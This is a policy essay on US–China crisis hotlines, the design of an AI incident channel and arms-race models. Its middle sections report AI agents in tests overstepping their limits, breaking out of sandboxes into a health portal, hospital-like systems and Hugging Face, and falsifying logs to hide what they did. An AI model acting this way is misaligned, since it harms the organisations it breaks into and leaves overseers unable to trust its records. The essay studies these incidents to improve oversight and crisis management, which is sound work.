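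The 2008 line, the Defense Telephone Link, was supposed to make military contact easier. To use it, one capital asks the other for a joint call or video conference on encrypted lines, and the agreement gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. Nothing in the agreement prevents an immediate conversation. But when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea in March 2009 and Americans called, "it just rang", said Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy. Officials from the two armed forces spoke about 24 hours later.

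David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and calls with holiday greetings. When a call concerned anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen".

General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, did reach his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. In the autumn of 2020 American officials learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise attack around the presidential election. Milley reportedly used the defence link to tell Li that he would call ahead of any attack and that "it's not going to be a surprise", according to Ruhl. After rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, he called Li again to say that the American government was stable and would not strike first. They talked for more than an hour. The United States had not planned an attack, but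 a country preparing one would have made the same promise, so the promise can have calmed Beijing only to the extent that other evidence, such as the movements of American forces, supported it.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. American officials failed to reach their Chinese counterparts during the crisis that followed, and Beijing cancelled several meetings, including that year's talks on safety at sea. Some of the meetings were due to resume after President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2022.

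That recovery had lasted less than three months when, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined, as China's defense ministry later confirmed. Washington had also withdrawn from contact when Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a visit to Beijing over the balloon. Mishra (2024), in *China*, notes that by April 2024 Blinken and China's foreign minister were again discussing how their armed forces should communicate.

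### Why Chinese officials do not answer

One explanation is that Chinese officers lack the authority to speak. Two generals can settle something in a conversation only if each can decide on the spot, but Chinese leaders agree on a position together before anyone speaks for them. Tong Zhao, a Chinese arms control scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Mishra that messages for the armed forces reportedly go to a central telecommunications office in Beijing, which decides which military body should get them. The explanation fits Sedney's experience and the 24 hours in 2009, but not the balloon case, in which the defence minister refused the call and his ministry publicly explained why.

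American officials more often say that Beijing withholds contact to show displeasure. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, accused China of opening and closing channels to signal how it felt about the United States. The cancelled meetings of 2022 are the clearest example. RSIS adds a strategic motive, citing a 2020 Chinese military text. *Science of Military Strategy* suggests that a country should use an unavoidable crisis to gain political advantage. An official who thinks this way may believe that answering early gives up the initiative.

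Chinese leaders also object to the purpose of hotlines, because they suspect that Americans want one so that they can provoke China and then talk their way out of the consequences. They reason that if a phone call can always limit the damage, American commanders can risk flying and sailing closer to China. Chinese leaders object to the operations themselves, and talks on how to conduct them safely could look like acceptance that they will continue.

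China's own statements are closest to this last account. The defence ministry said it had refused Austin's call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, and that the shootdown had "seriously violated international norms and set a pernicious precedent". On that view, the United States had done something wrong, and a call would have treated it as a misunderstanding. Zhao likewise traces much of China's reluctance to a disagreement with Western countries over which military behaviour is risky. But he does not think China rejects crisis communication in general. He says China has long regarded crisis management as a useful subject, and usually prefers a private, direct exchange with the other government when it truly fears escalation. Before Washington and Beijing had direct contact in the early 1970s, China sent messages through Pakistan and Romania.

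That helps to explain why Li answered and Wei did not. In 2020 and 2021 the Chinese side was frightened, and Milley was offering reassurance and asking for nothing. In 2001, 2022 and 2023 the Americans wanted Beijing's help to calm a situation for which Beijing blamed them. Two answered calls are too few to prove the pattern. If it holds, Beijing would be quick to take a call about an American AI system that had escaped control, and slower to take one in which Washington demanded an explanation for a Chinese system.

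### How much hotlines help, and which ones last

Evidence that hotlines prevent escalation is thin. According to the Arms Control Association, neither Washington nor Moscow has ever published an official list of the times they used theirs. We also can't know how the 1967 war would have gone without the hotline. Governments that want to avoid a war are more likely to set up a hotline and answer it, so their caution, rather than the hotline, may explain a peaceful outcome. Accounts of US–China calls are also biased toward failures, because most come from American officials, who have reason to complain publicly about refused calls, while calls that quietly settle something may stay secret.

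No fighting followed the American calls that went unanswered from 1999 to 2023. In most of those cases, however, the event was already over when the Americans called. The aircraft had landed, for example, or the balloon was in the sea. A day's delay reduced goodwill but did not let the damage grow. An AI system still spreading through computer networks would have more time to spread with each hour that a call went unanswered, so a rule that allows 48 hours for a response would be of little use.

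Hotlines are also meant to help limit or end a nuclear war once it has begun, though this use has never been tested. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought it essential, because two enemies cannot agree on limits without some way of talking. Miller reports that Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, concluded in 1991 that the Moscow link would not survive a nuclear exchange. Even so, a line costs very little compared with the disaster it might help avoid, and Miller defends it as insurance.

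Lines that carry routine technical messages may survive political quarrels better than lines between ministers. Under the 2015 arrangement for space, the American military can warn its Chinese counterparts of an imminent satellite collision without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. Both countries lose if the satellites collide, and passing on the warning concedes nothing. In the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, when US–Russian relations were at their worst in decades, the two militaries likewise set up a line to keep their forces from clashing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022) says the success of a similar line in Syria probably inspired this one.

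Technical channels do not always outlast political ones. China's talks with the United States on safety at sea were technical, yet the Chinese delegation failed to appear in 2020 and Beijing cancelled the talks in 2022. The line between the leaders in Washington and Moscow, the most political of all, has stayed open since 1963. What a government gains by cutting contact may be a better predictor of whether a channel survives. Cancelling a scheduled meeting is a visible protest that does the government little harm, whereas ignoring a collision warning sends no public message and could lead to the loss of a satellite.

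Warnings about AI would fall somewhere between the two. A government that hears about a dangerous system in time can protect its own networks, so it has a reason to keep listening whatever it thinks of the sender. The sender risks more than it would with a warning about a satellite, because others can already track a satellite's orbit, while a report of an AI accident may reveal what the system can do and how badly its developer controlled it.

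## What an AI incident channel needs in order to be believed

The hardest message for an AI incident channel to carry would be one government's admission to its rival that an AI system from its territory had done harm in the rival's, and that nobody had ordered it to. The rival might have only hours to decide whether to believe this, perhaps while the damage was still spreading. The September 2026 texts do not specify what should accompany such a message. A hypothetical case shows what each side would know and when, and the real intrusions of 2026 show how realistic that case is.

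### A hospital intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose an American company leaves an AI agent running overnight on a test of its hacking skills. At 9 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco (midnight in Washington and 1 p.m. Wednesday in Beijing), the agent gets out of the test environment and onto the internet. It enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

By the third hour it has an administrator's rights. That pace is realistic. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports an FBI warning about intruders who used an AI tool to reach this stage in under three hours. In the fourth hour the hospital's laboratory and appointment systems fail, and doctors switch to paper. The hospital is the first to know that something is wrong, but it can't yet tell whether the cause is an intrusion or a software fault. By the eighth hour its technicians have found thousands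 of commands, sent from rented servers in the United States faster than any person could type, and they conclude that an AI agent is at work.

This evidence fits four explanations equally well: an accident in an American laboratory, an American intelligence operation, a criminal with a subscription to an American model, or a third country trying to frame Washington. To attribute the intrusion, Chinese investigators need to know which model carried it out, who was running it and whether that person meant to attack. The hospital's records may help identify the model. The company's account records would quickly show who was running it, but the investigators don't have them.

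In the twelfth hour, at 9 a.m. in San Francisco, the company's staff read the test records and see what the agent has done. They stop it, preserve the records and start looking for someone in government to tell. An American official gets through to Beijing in the sixteenth hour, at 5 a.m. there, and says that the agent belongs to a private company, that no one ordered the intrusion and that the agent has stopped. By then the Chinese side has had evidence of an American attack for eight hours, with no explanation.

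The company's records could confirm much of this. If they list the time of each command and the accounts and servers the agent used, Chinese technicians can compare them with the hospital's logs. The technicians can also check whether the commands have stopped.

### The agent intrusions of 2026

This timetable is generous to the company. In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines in an internal test. When an Australian government website refused it some of the data, the agent got round the restrictions and into the system behind a health statistics portal. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it entered on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this on 11 August. The company emailed a public mailbox on 10 September, and five days later the agency that runs the portal alerted Australia's signals intelligence agency. OpenAI therefore took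 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to report it to the government of a US ally.

Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that Australia's own systems had also missed the intrusion. OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, but no patient records. If a Chinese ministry had noticed the same intrusion on its own systems in July, it would have seen an American break-in that OpenAI did not yet know about and Washington could not have explained.

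Anthropic found three intrusions into real organisations only by going back through 141,006 test runs. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Although the institute's researchers had run the test themselves, they were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A foreign government with only the victim's records would know far less about what the agent "intended".

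The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is the case closest to the hospital example because the victim noticed first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous agent had carried out from end to end. The company had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face's chief executive said the same day that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

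After its statement, OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) also reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, cut off its researchers' access to it, and engaged two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. But Hugging Face had accepted the explanation a week before it published the account, and had little reason to think that OpenAI wanted to attack it. Beijing would be more suspicious of Washington from the start and would need the evidence sooner.

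### The December reports of a breach linked to China

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected links to China had used an AI tool called Artex to break into systems at several US agencies. According to Gulf News, the newspaper tied Artex to suspected intrusions at the Agriculture Department and into an FBI crime database, while a separate breach at the CIA involved an unclassified system. If the reports are right, people chose these targets and sent the software after them, so it would be false to call the intrusions an accident. China has not made that claim. Its embassy said that China opposes hacking and objects to disinformation that smears it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

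It is also uncertain who was behind the intrusions. A Chinese engineer reportedly released Artex in the summer to help organisations strengthen their defences, and attackers then adopted it, according to The Asian Age's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in FBI, CIA Breaches Using AI*. Anyone can run the tool, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI named no state in its alert of 13 November. Microsoft has seen a China-aligned group use Artex against hundreds of organisations, but this does not show that the same group broke into the American agencies.

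The country where an AI model was made is a poor guide to who used it in an attack. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that in 2025 a hacking group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used an American model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic could investigate because the hackers were using its service, and the investigation still took ten days. When attackers download a model and run it themselves, no company has records of how they used it. This would put Beijing at a disadvantage in an incident channel, since many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. If attackers used a downloaded Chinese model to break into an American hospital's systems, the Chinese government might truthfully deny any involvement but have no logs to offer.

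### Why a bare denial carries little information

A government that attacked and one that did not have the same reason to say "it wasn't us". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much such a statement is worth. If A stands for "the intrusion was an accident" and E for the message that arrives, the rule is:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)]

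Suppose that 30% of intrusions like the one in Chengdu are accidents. If the sending government calls after 90% of accidents, and also calls after 60% of attacks to claim they were accidents, then 100 intrusions produce 27 honest calls and 42 dishonest ones. A call therefore raises the probability of an accident from 30% to only 39%, and the receiving government should still think an attack more likely.

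Now suppose the call counts only if it comes with logs and a shutdown that the victim can check, and that only 10% of attackers would provide these. There are still 27 honest calls but only seven dishonest ones, so belief rises to 79%. A denial leaves belief at 30%, because every accused government issues one, guilty or not.

Silence is also evidence. If 90% of accidental senders and 60% of attackers would call, a government that hears nothing should lower its estimate of the probability of an accident to about 10%. In the Chengdu case, silence from a company that hasn't yet noticed the incident would look the same as silence from an attacker.

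These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first. During a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officials might think that only 5% of American intrusions were accidents. The same logs and shutdown would then raise their confidence that this one was an accident to 32%, which is probably too little to stop a retaliation already in preparation. Good evidence helps most in calm periods, and a crisis may require several independent pieces of it.

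### Evidence that an attacker would not want to give

A costly signal is an action that an honest sender is willing to take but a liar would rather avoid. The best one in the Chengdu case is a complete list of the accounts, servers and hidden access points that the agent used. A company that wants its agent out of the hospital loses little by handing over the list. A spy service that hands it over gives up its access, and if it leaves something out, the hospital may find the omission and expose the lie. The signal is weaker against a saboteur who wanted to shut the hospital for one day, because the saboteur no longer needs the access by the time of the call.

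Logs also have to be genuine. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face case and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company could therefore pass on, in good faith, logs that its own agent had altered. It could guard against this by copying the logs during a test to storage the agent cannot reach, and depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of them with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the logs, so it would reveal later tampering. It would not prove that the test itself was genuine, since an intelligence agency could stage one.

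The claim that the agent has stopped can be wrong for the same reason. An agent that has escaped its test environment may have left copies running elsewhere, and the official on the line may not know about them. A careful sender would report which copies it has stopped and say it is still searching for others.

Outside investigators can help, but not within hours. For its own incidents, Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement that gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the intrusions and lets employees share confidential information with METR. A similar investigation could settle a dispute between governments before it damages trust on their next call. But Beijing might not accept an American organisation as neutral, so the two sides would have to agree on investigators in advance.

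Sharing this evidence is also risky for honest senders, because test records show how well a model can hack and the victim's logs show what its defenders can see. If only half of accidental senders were willing to hand over logs, a call with logs would still raise belief to 68%, but the other half would look like attackers, with a 19% chance of being believed. The channel should require the least evidence that still separates the two groups. A list of times, accounts and servers reveals much less than a full transcript of the model's work.

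### Four published designs

Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, along with a written agreement modeled on the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. Two designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Godek and Elmgren mainly propose a standing dialogue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh provisionally recommend a narrower line that carries only notifications.

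| | Ruhl | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A new or existing hotline and a written agreement | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups | A notification channel, perhaps within the AI dialogue |
| What counts | Civilian and military AI incidents | Definitions that the two sides would develop together | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response |
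| Duty to warn | Clauses like those of 1971 | Procedures to be established | None; warnings are voluntary |
| Who takes part | Leaders and armed forces, through crisis lines | Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity staff | Foreign ministries with technical agencies |
| Between crises | A shared habit of using hotlines | Regular meetings and reviews after incidents | Regular non-emergency messages |

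The fourth design, from the Institute for Security and Technology, is more an argument than a detailed plan. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. In an earlier piece, *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described a trip to China where they argued that loss of control over AI is a danger to both countries, and found a basis for structured dialogue. Karson Elmgren co-wrote that piece and both IAPS designs, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

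### Definitions and thresholds

Elmgren and Koh's proposed definition would exclude most of the 2026 incidents. Neither the Australian portal incident nor the Hugging Face one needed an urgent, large-scale response, and even an incident at a single hospital might not qualify. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who spoke to VOA, would use a much lower threshold, counting cases where an agent gains unauthorised access to systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, which would cover the hospital but not the portal.

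Reserving the channel for serious incidents keeps it free for emergencies but gives the staff at each end little practice. Reporting minor incidents too would give them that practice, but as AI agents spread, it may also bring more reports than they can handle. Separate thresholds for technical staff and officials would work better than a single one. Technical staff could exchange short notices of every confirmed intrusion across the border, and officials would call only when a service people depend on had failed or the intrusion was still spreading. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about incidents that involve nuclear command.

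Excluding hostile acts creates a harder problem. Elmgren and Koh would leave "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other mechanisms. This is sensible, because neither government will discuss its spying on a safety line. Trump said of the December reports that "we spy on China, they spy on us". But in the eighth hour of the Chengdu case, nobody knows whether the incident is an attack, and if the Chinese side has to rule one out before it may use the channel, it will call too late. The 1971 agreement avoided this problem by covering "unexplained" incidents as well as accidents. An AI agreement could similarly define an incident by its effects and leave the cause for later.

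The two sides also have to write the definition together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on the common framework for reporting AI incidents from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China is not a member, which may limit the framework's appeal in Beijing.

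### Who reports, who answers and what stays secret

Washington cannot warn Beijing of an accident that an American company has kept to itself. Triolo therefore thinks both governments first need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh would start building the channel before such rules exist, because that will take time. Both can be right, but without the rules the channel will go unused during most accidents, which will make it less credible. In September 2026 OpenAI conceded that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

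The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice offers the beginnings of a standard. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious incident's timeline, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and their response, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary. This list would be a good template for the second message on a US–China line, but the code's deadlines of two to 15 days would be too long, since the Chengdu intrusion does its damage in four hours.

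Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, handle the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models with the leading companies. The Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military channels most. But the economic officials who negotiated the September agreement belong to none of these bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also counts nine or more American institutions with a stake in frontier AI and finds none that is clearly responsible for diplomacy with China on its risks.

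Whoever staffs the channel needs both technical knowledge and the authority to speak. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want delegations that pair senior officials with experts. That pairing matters more on a night shift, when there is no time to find a missing official or expert. To test whether it works, one side could send the other an invented incident without warning, say twice a year, and time the reply.

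Triolo also told VOA that the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan proposes "selective sharing", which begins with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and grows from there. That is a good way to start a dialogue, but in an emergency an attacker could supply the same public information. Selective sharing therefore does little to make a message believable unless the message includes something the victim can check. The sending government could still withhold the company's name and the model's test scores.

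### What each takeoff speed does to the designs

If a takeoff lasts years, the dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose is the strongest of the four. Its subgroups could revise definitions as agents change and review each incident afterwards, and officials would get to know the counterparts they may one day have to believe. Its weakness is that it is modeled on the US–China military talks on safety at sea, which Beijing has cancelled in protest before. The two governments would also have time to form the habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues want.

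If takeoff lasted only months, a body that meets twice a year might meet once. Elmgren and Koh's line would still work if it were already running, but the fact that it is voluntary would become a weakness. The logs that make an accident believable would reveal how advanced the sender's models were, just when that secret was most valuable, so honest governments would hold back. Forgery would also become easier. If half of attackers could produce convincing logs and a staged shutdown, rather than a tenth, a call with evidence would raise belief in an accident to only 44%, barely more than a call without evidence does now. A written duty like Ruhl's would hold up better, because a government that stayed silent would be violating it. His proposal for advance notice of major training runs would fare worse, because the leader would have to announce its own progress.

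Ruhl also imagines that an AI system in a third country starts gathering money and probing critical infrastructure, and that the United States and China "may have only minutes" to act together. In a takeoff lasting weeks, many incidents could leave that little time. An agent might move through thousands of networks before a diplomat could find an interpreter. None of the four designs specifies what should happen if the two governments can't talk first.

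### What to agree before there is no time to talk

The first message could follow a fixed form that lists when the activity began, which servers and accounts it came from, and what the sender has and has not stopped. If the form leaves out who is at fault, a duty officer can send it without asking a minister. The two governments would have to give that authority in advance. Judging by past calls, this may be harder for China.

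Companies would need standing orders to stop an agent as soon as they find it in a foreign system, and to keep its records. The receiving country could block the traffic and disconnect its networks at once, since neither step harms the other side. Retaliation is more difficult. A promise to wait, say, 12 hours after a warning would give an honest sender time to produce evidence, but it would also let any attacker gain 12 hours without retaliation by sending a false warning. The 60% in the example would then climb towards 100%. The wait should therefore depend on things the victim can check for itself, beginning only when the sender's list matches the victim's logs and ending if the commands resume.

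Software could send the first notice within seconds of detecting an intrusion and compare the two sets of logs as they arrived. But an agent able to falsify its developer's logs might also try to forge a warning or suppress a real one. The keys that authenticate messages would therefore have to be kept in equipment that no AI agent can reach, and a person at each end would have to be able to call the other to compare what the machines report. These people could not keep up with the incident, but they could still prevent an automated alarm from becoming an order to strike back.

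## Why rivals accept limits, and how a fast shift in power undoes them

An incident channel requires each government to give up a little secrecy. Governments need a stronger reason to accept a limit on development, because each would give up capability that its rival might go on building. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic reason in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which treated arms control as cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. Two governments that deeply distrust each other can still both gain from a rule, as long as each can see whether the other keeps it or can respond in time if the other breaks it.

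Robert Jervis explained in 1978 why rivals often miss such gains. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both can end up worse off even though neither wanted to attack. Jervis thought the dilemma was mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

AI does badly on the second test, since a data centre looks the same whether its models are designing vaccines or looking for weaknesses in a power grid. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to examine both. Experts disagree about the first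 test. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance through new biological weapons, and others who want developers to steer it towards defence.

### Three games the two countries might be playing

Whether restraint can last depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose each gives 100 points to winning a race to superintelligence with the AI under control, 60 to both countries holding back, 10 to losing that race, and 0 to a loss of control, which ruins both. A country that races alone is sure to finish first, and if both race, each has an even chance. Both governments put the risk of losing control at 10% if one country races and 20% if both do, since a close contest leaves less time for safety. In each cell below, country A's expected points come first.

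| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 9, 90 |
| A races | 90, 9 | 44, 44 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A scores more by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 90 by racing instead of 60, and if B races, A gets 44 by racing instead of 9. The same is true for B, so both race and get 44 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. Promises do not help, because each side would want to break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

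Now suppose both governments fear AI more, but nothing else changes. They put the risk of losing control at 50% if one races and 60% if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 5, 50 |
| A races | 50, 5 | 22, 22 |

Racing alone now scores lower than joint restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each country holds back if it trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise races. With these numbers, each must think the other is at least 63% likely to hold back. If the risks were 80% and 90%, 8% would be enough.

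In the third case, one country is well ahead and optimistic. It believes the lower risk estimates in the first table, while the follower believes the higher ones. Both think the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both race.

| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 60, 60 | 9, 50 |
| Leader races | 90, 5 | 73, 8 |

The leader prefers a race between the two, where its payoff is 73, to joint restraint. It would refuse a limit even if it trusted the follower, so reassurance from the follower doesn't help. The follower would like a limit, but it races too, because racing gives it 8 instead of 5.

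The payoffs depend on how dangerous a country thinks racing is and how much it thinks winning is worth. If winning is worth 100, a country prefers joint restraint to racing alone only if it puts the risk of racing alone above 40%. If winning were worth only 70, because the loser could soon catch up, a risk of 14% would be enough.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The same assumption implies that racing is dangerous, because a system that strong would be the worst possible one to lose control of, would give rivals a reason to attack the project, and would put whoever ran it beyond the reach of courts and elections.

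Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to those who mention only the prize, but it does not prove that both countries prefer restraint. They think a "non-negligible" chance of these disasters is enough to make restraint preferable, but in the first table racing is still the better choice at a risk of 10 to 20%. In one of their own examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. Washington regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. It would hold back if it could bring its estimate for China below 10%.

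*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases in one model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The model varies the harm a catastrophe would do, the value of winning, the gap between the countries and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When the harm is great enough, both countries pause without needing any assurance. When it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it expects the other to. When it is smaller still, they race, especially if they are nearly level. In a fourth case, the leader would pause, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

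In this model, uncertainty encourages restraint because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. A fast takeoff would reduce that uncertainty as superintelligence came visibly closer. Roussel and colleagues concede that the prospects for a moratorium look limited today, but expect them to improve as fear of losing control spreads. Much of their evidence consists of open letters and polls from 2023, which are a poor guide to the views of the few officials who would decide. In public, the Trump administration sounds most like the leader in the third table. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

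### What race models add, and when knowing more is dangerous

A country can also stay in a race and cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams will give up to win. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, and at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum capability, the more differences in capability decide who wins, compared with cutting corners.

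For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but more information can. Teams are safest when none knows any capability, even its own. When each knows both capabilities, the leader cuts corners on safety if its rival is close behind. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability, so a gap of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Learning the rival's capability lowers the risk in the second row of the table and raises it in the third. Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the first case of the third row, having five teams instead of two would raise it from zero to 60%, which is a reason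 to count competing companies as well as countries.

In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k stands for a country's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is:

P(A wins) = e^(m × k_A) / [e^(m × k_A) + e^(m × k_B)]

The number m measures how decisive a lead is in the race. With m at 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning, and with m at 10 it gives more than 99%. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is low, because countries that find they are far apart compete less. It is more dangerous than secrecy when m is high, because countries that find they are level drop their precautions. In the example that the three researchers plot, the switch comes when m is about 6.

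Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate both effects. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages" but offered no proof, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the two were close in space technology, and it set off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that proof of a large Soviet missile lead might have discouraged the American build-up. This is doubtful, because such proof might also have frightened Washington into building faster.

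They expect governments to believe a race is decisive when those governments expect quick progress. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published key results on fission. Once the United States could forecast how long the work would take, it spent heavily. It also went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A fast AI takeoff would push governments towards believing that the AI race is decisive, and so towards the conditions in which learning that a rival is close is most dangerous.

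Inspections can still be worthwhile, because the dangerous information in both models is how capable the rival is. An inspector can check whether a data centre is idle, as the rival promised, without revealing how good the rival's best AI model is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

The follower can be the more reckless of the two. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another strategic model, a capable follower gambles on a risky technology when the rivals are highly hostile, while a weak or only moderately hostile one waits until it has caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found what its title states. One remedy is for the leader to share other discoveries if the follower gives up the risky technology. *The IAEA Solution* shows that this bargain can be self-enforcing,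 but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

In the models so far, rivals cannot stop and start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Racing makes profits grow faster but exposes both firms to the disaster. Both do better by keeping pace with safety research when the effective rate of disaster exceeds the extra growth from racing. If profits grew by 10% a year with racing and 5% with keeping pace, the break-even rate of disaster would be about 5% a year.

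Restraint can be better for both sides and still be unstable. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk both firms race, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk only pacing is. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Faster safety research favours pacing because it shortens the wait for a firm that pauses. In a fast takeoff, capabilities might advance faster than safety research, which would make pauses longer and harder to sustain. Hidden progress inside a company also weakens restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when monitoring is poor, rivals that share a wish to stop end up in a contest over who stops first.

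### Is China racing for superintelligence?

If China is not trying to build superintelligence, an American sprint to get there first could push it to start. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the two countries are in such a race. They see neither the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race nor a public Chinese effort to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the subject and concludes that the story of a Chinese race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Technology companies that gain from light regulation do much of the lobbying. Paul Triolo wrote in 2025, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces.

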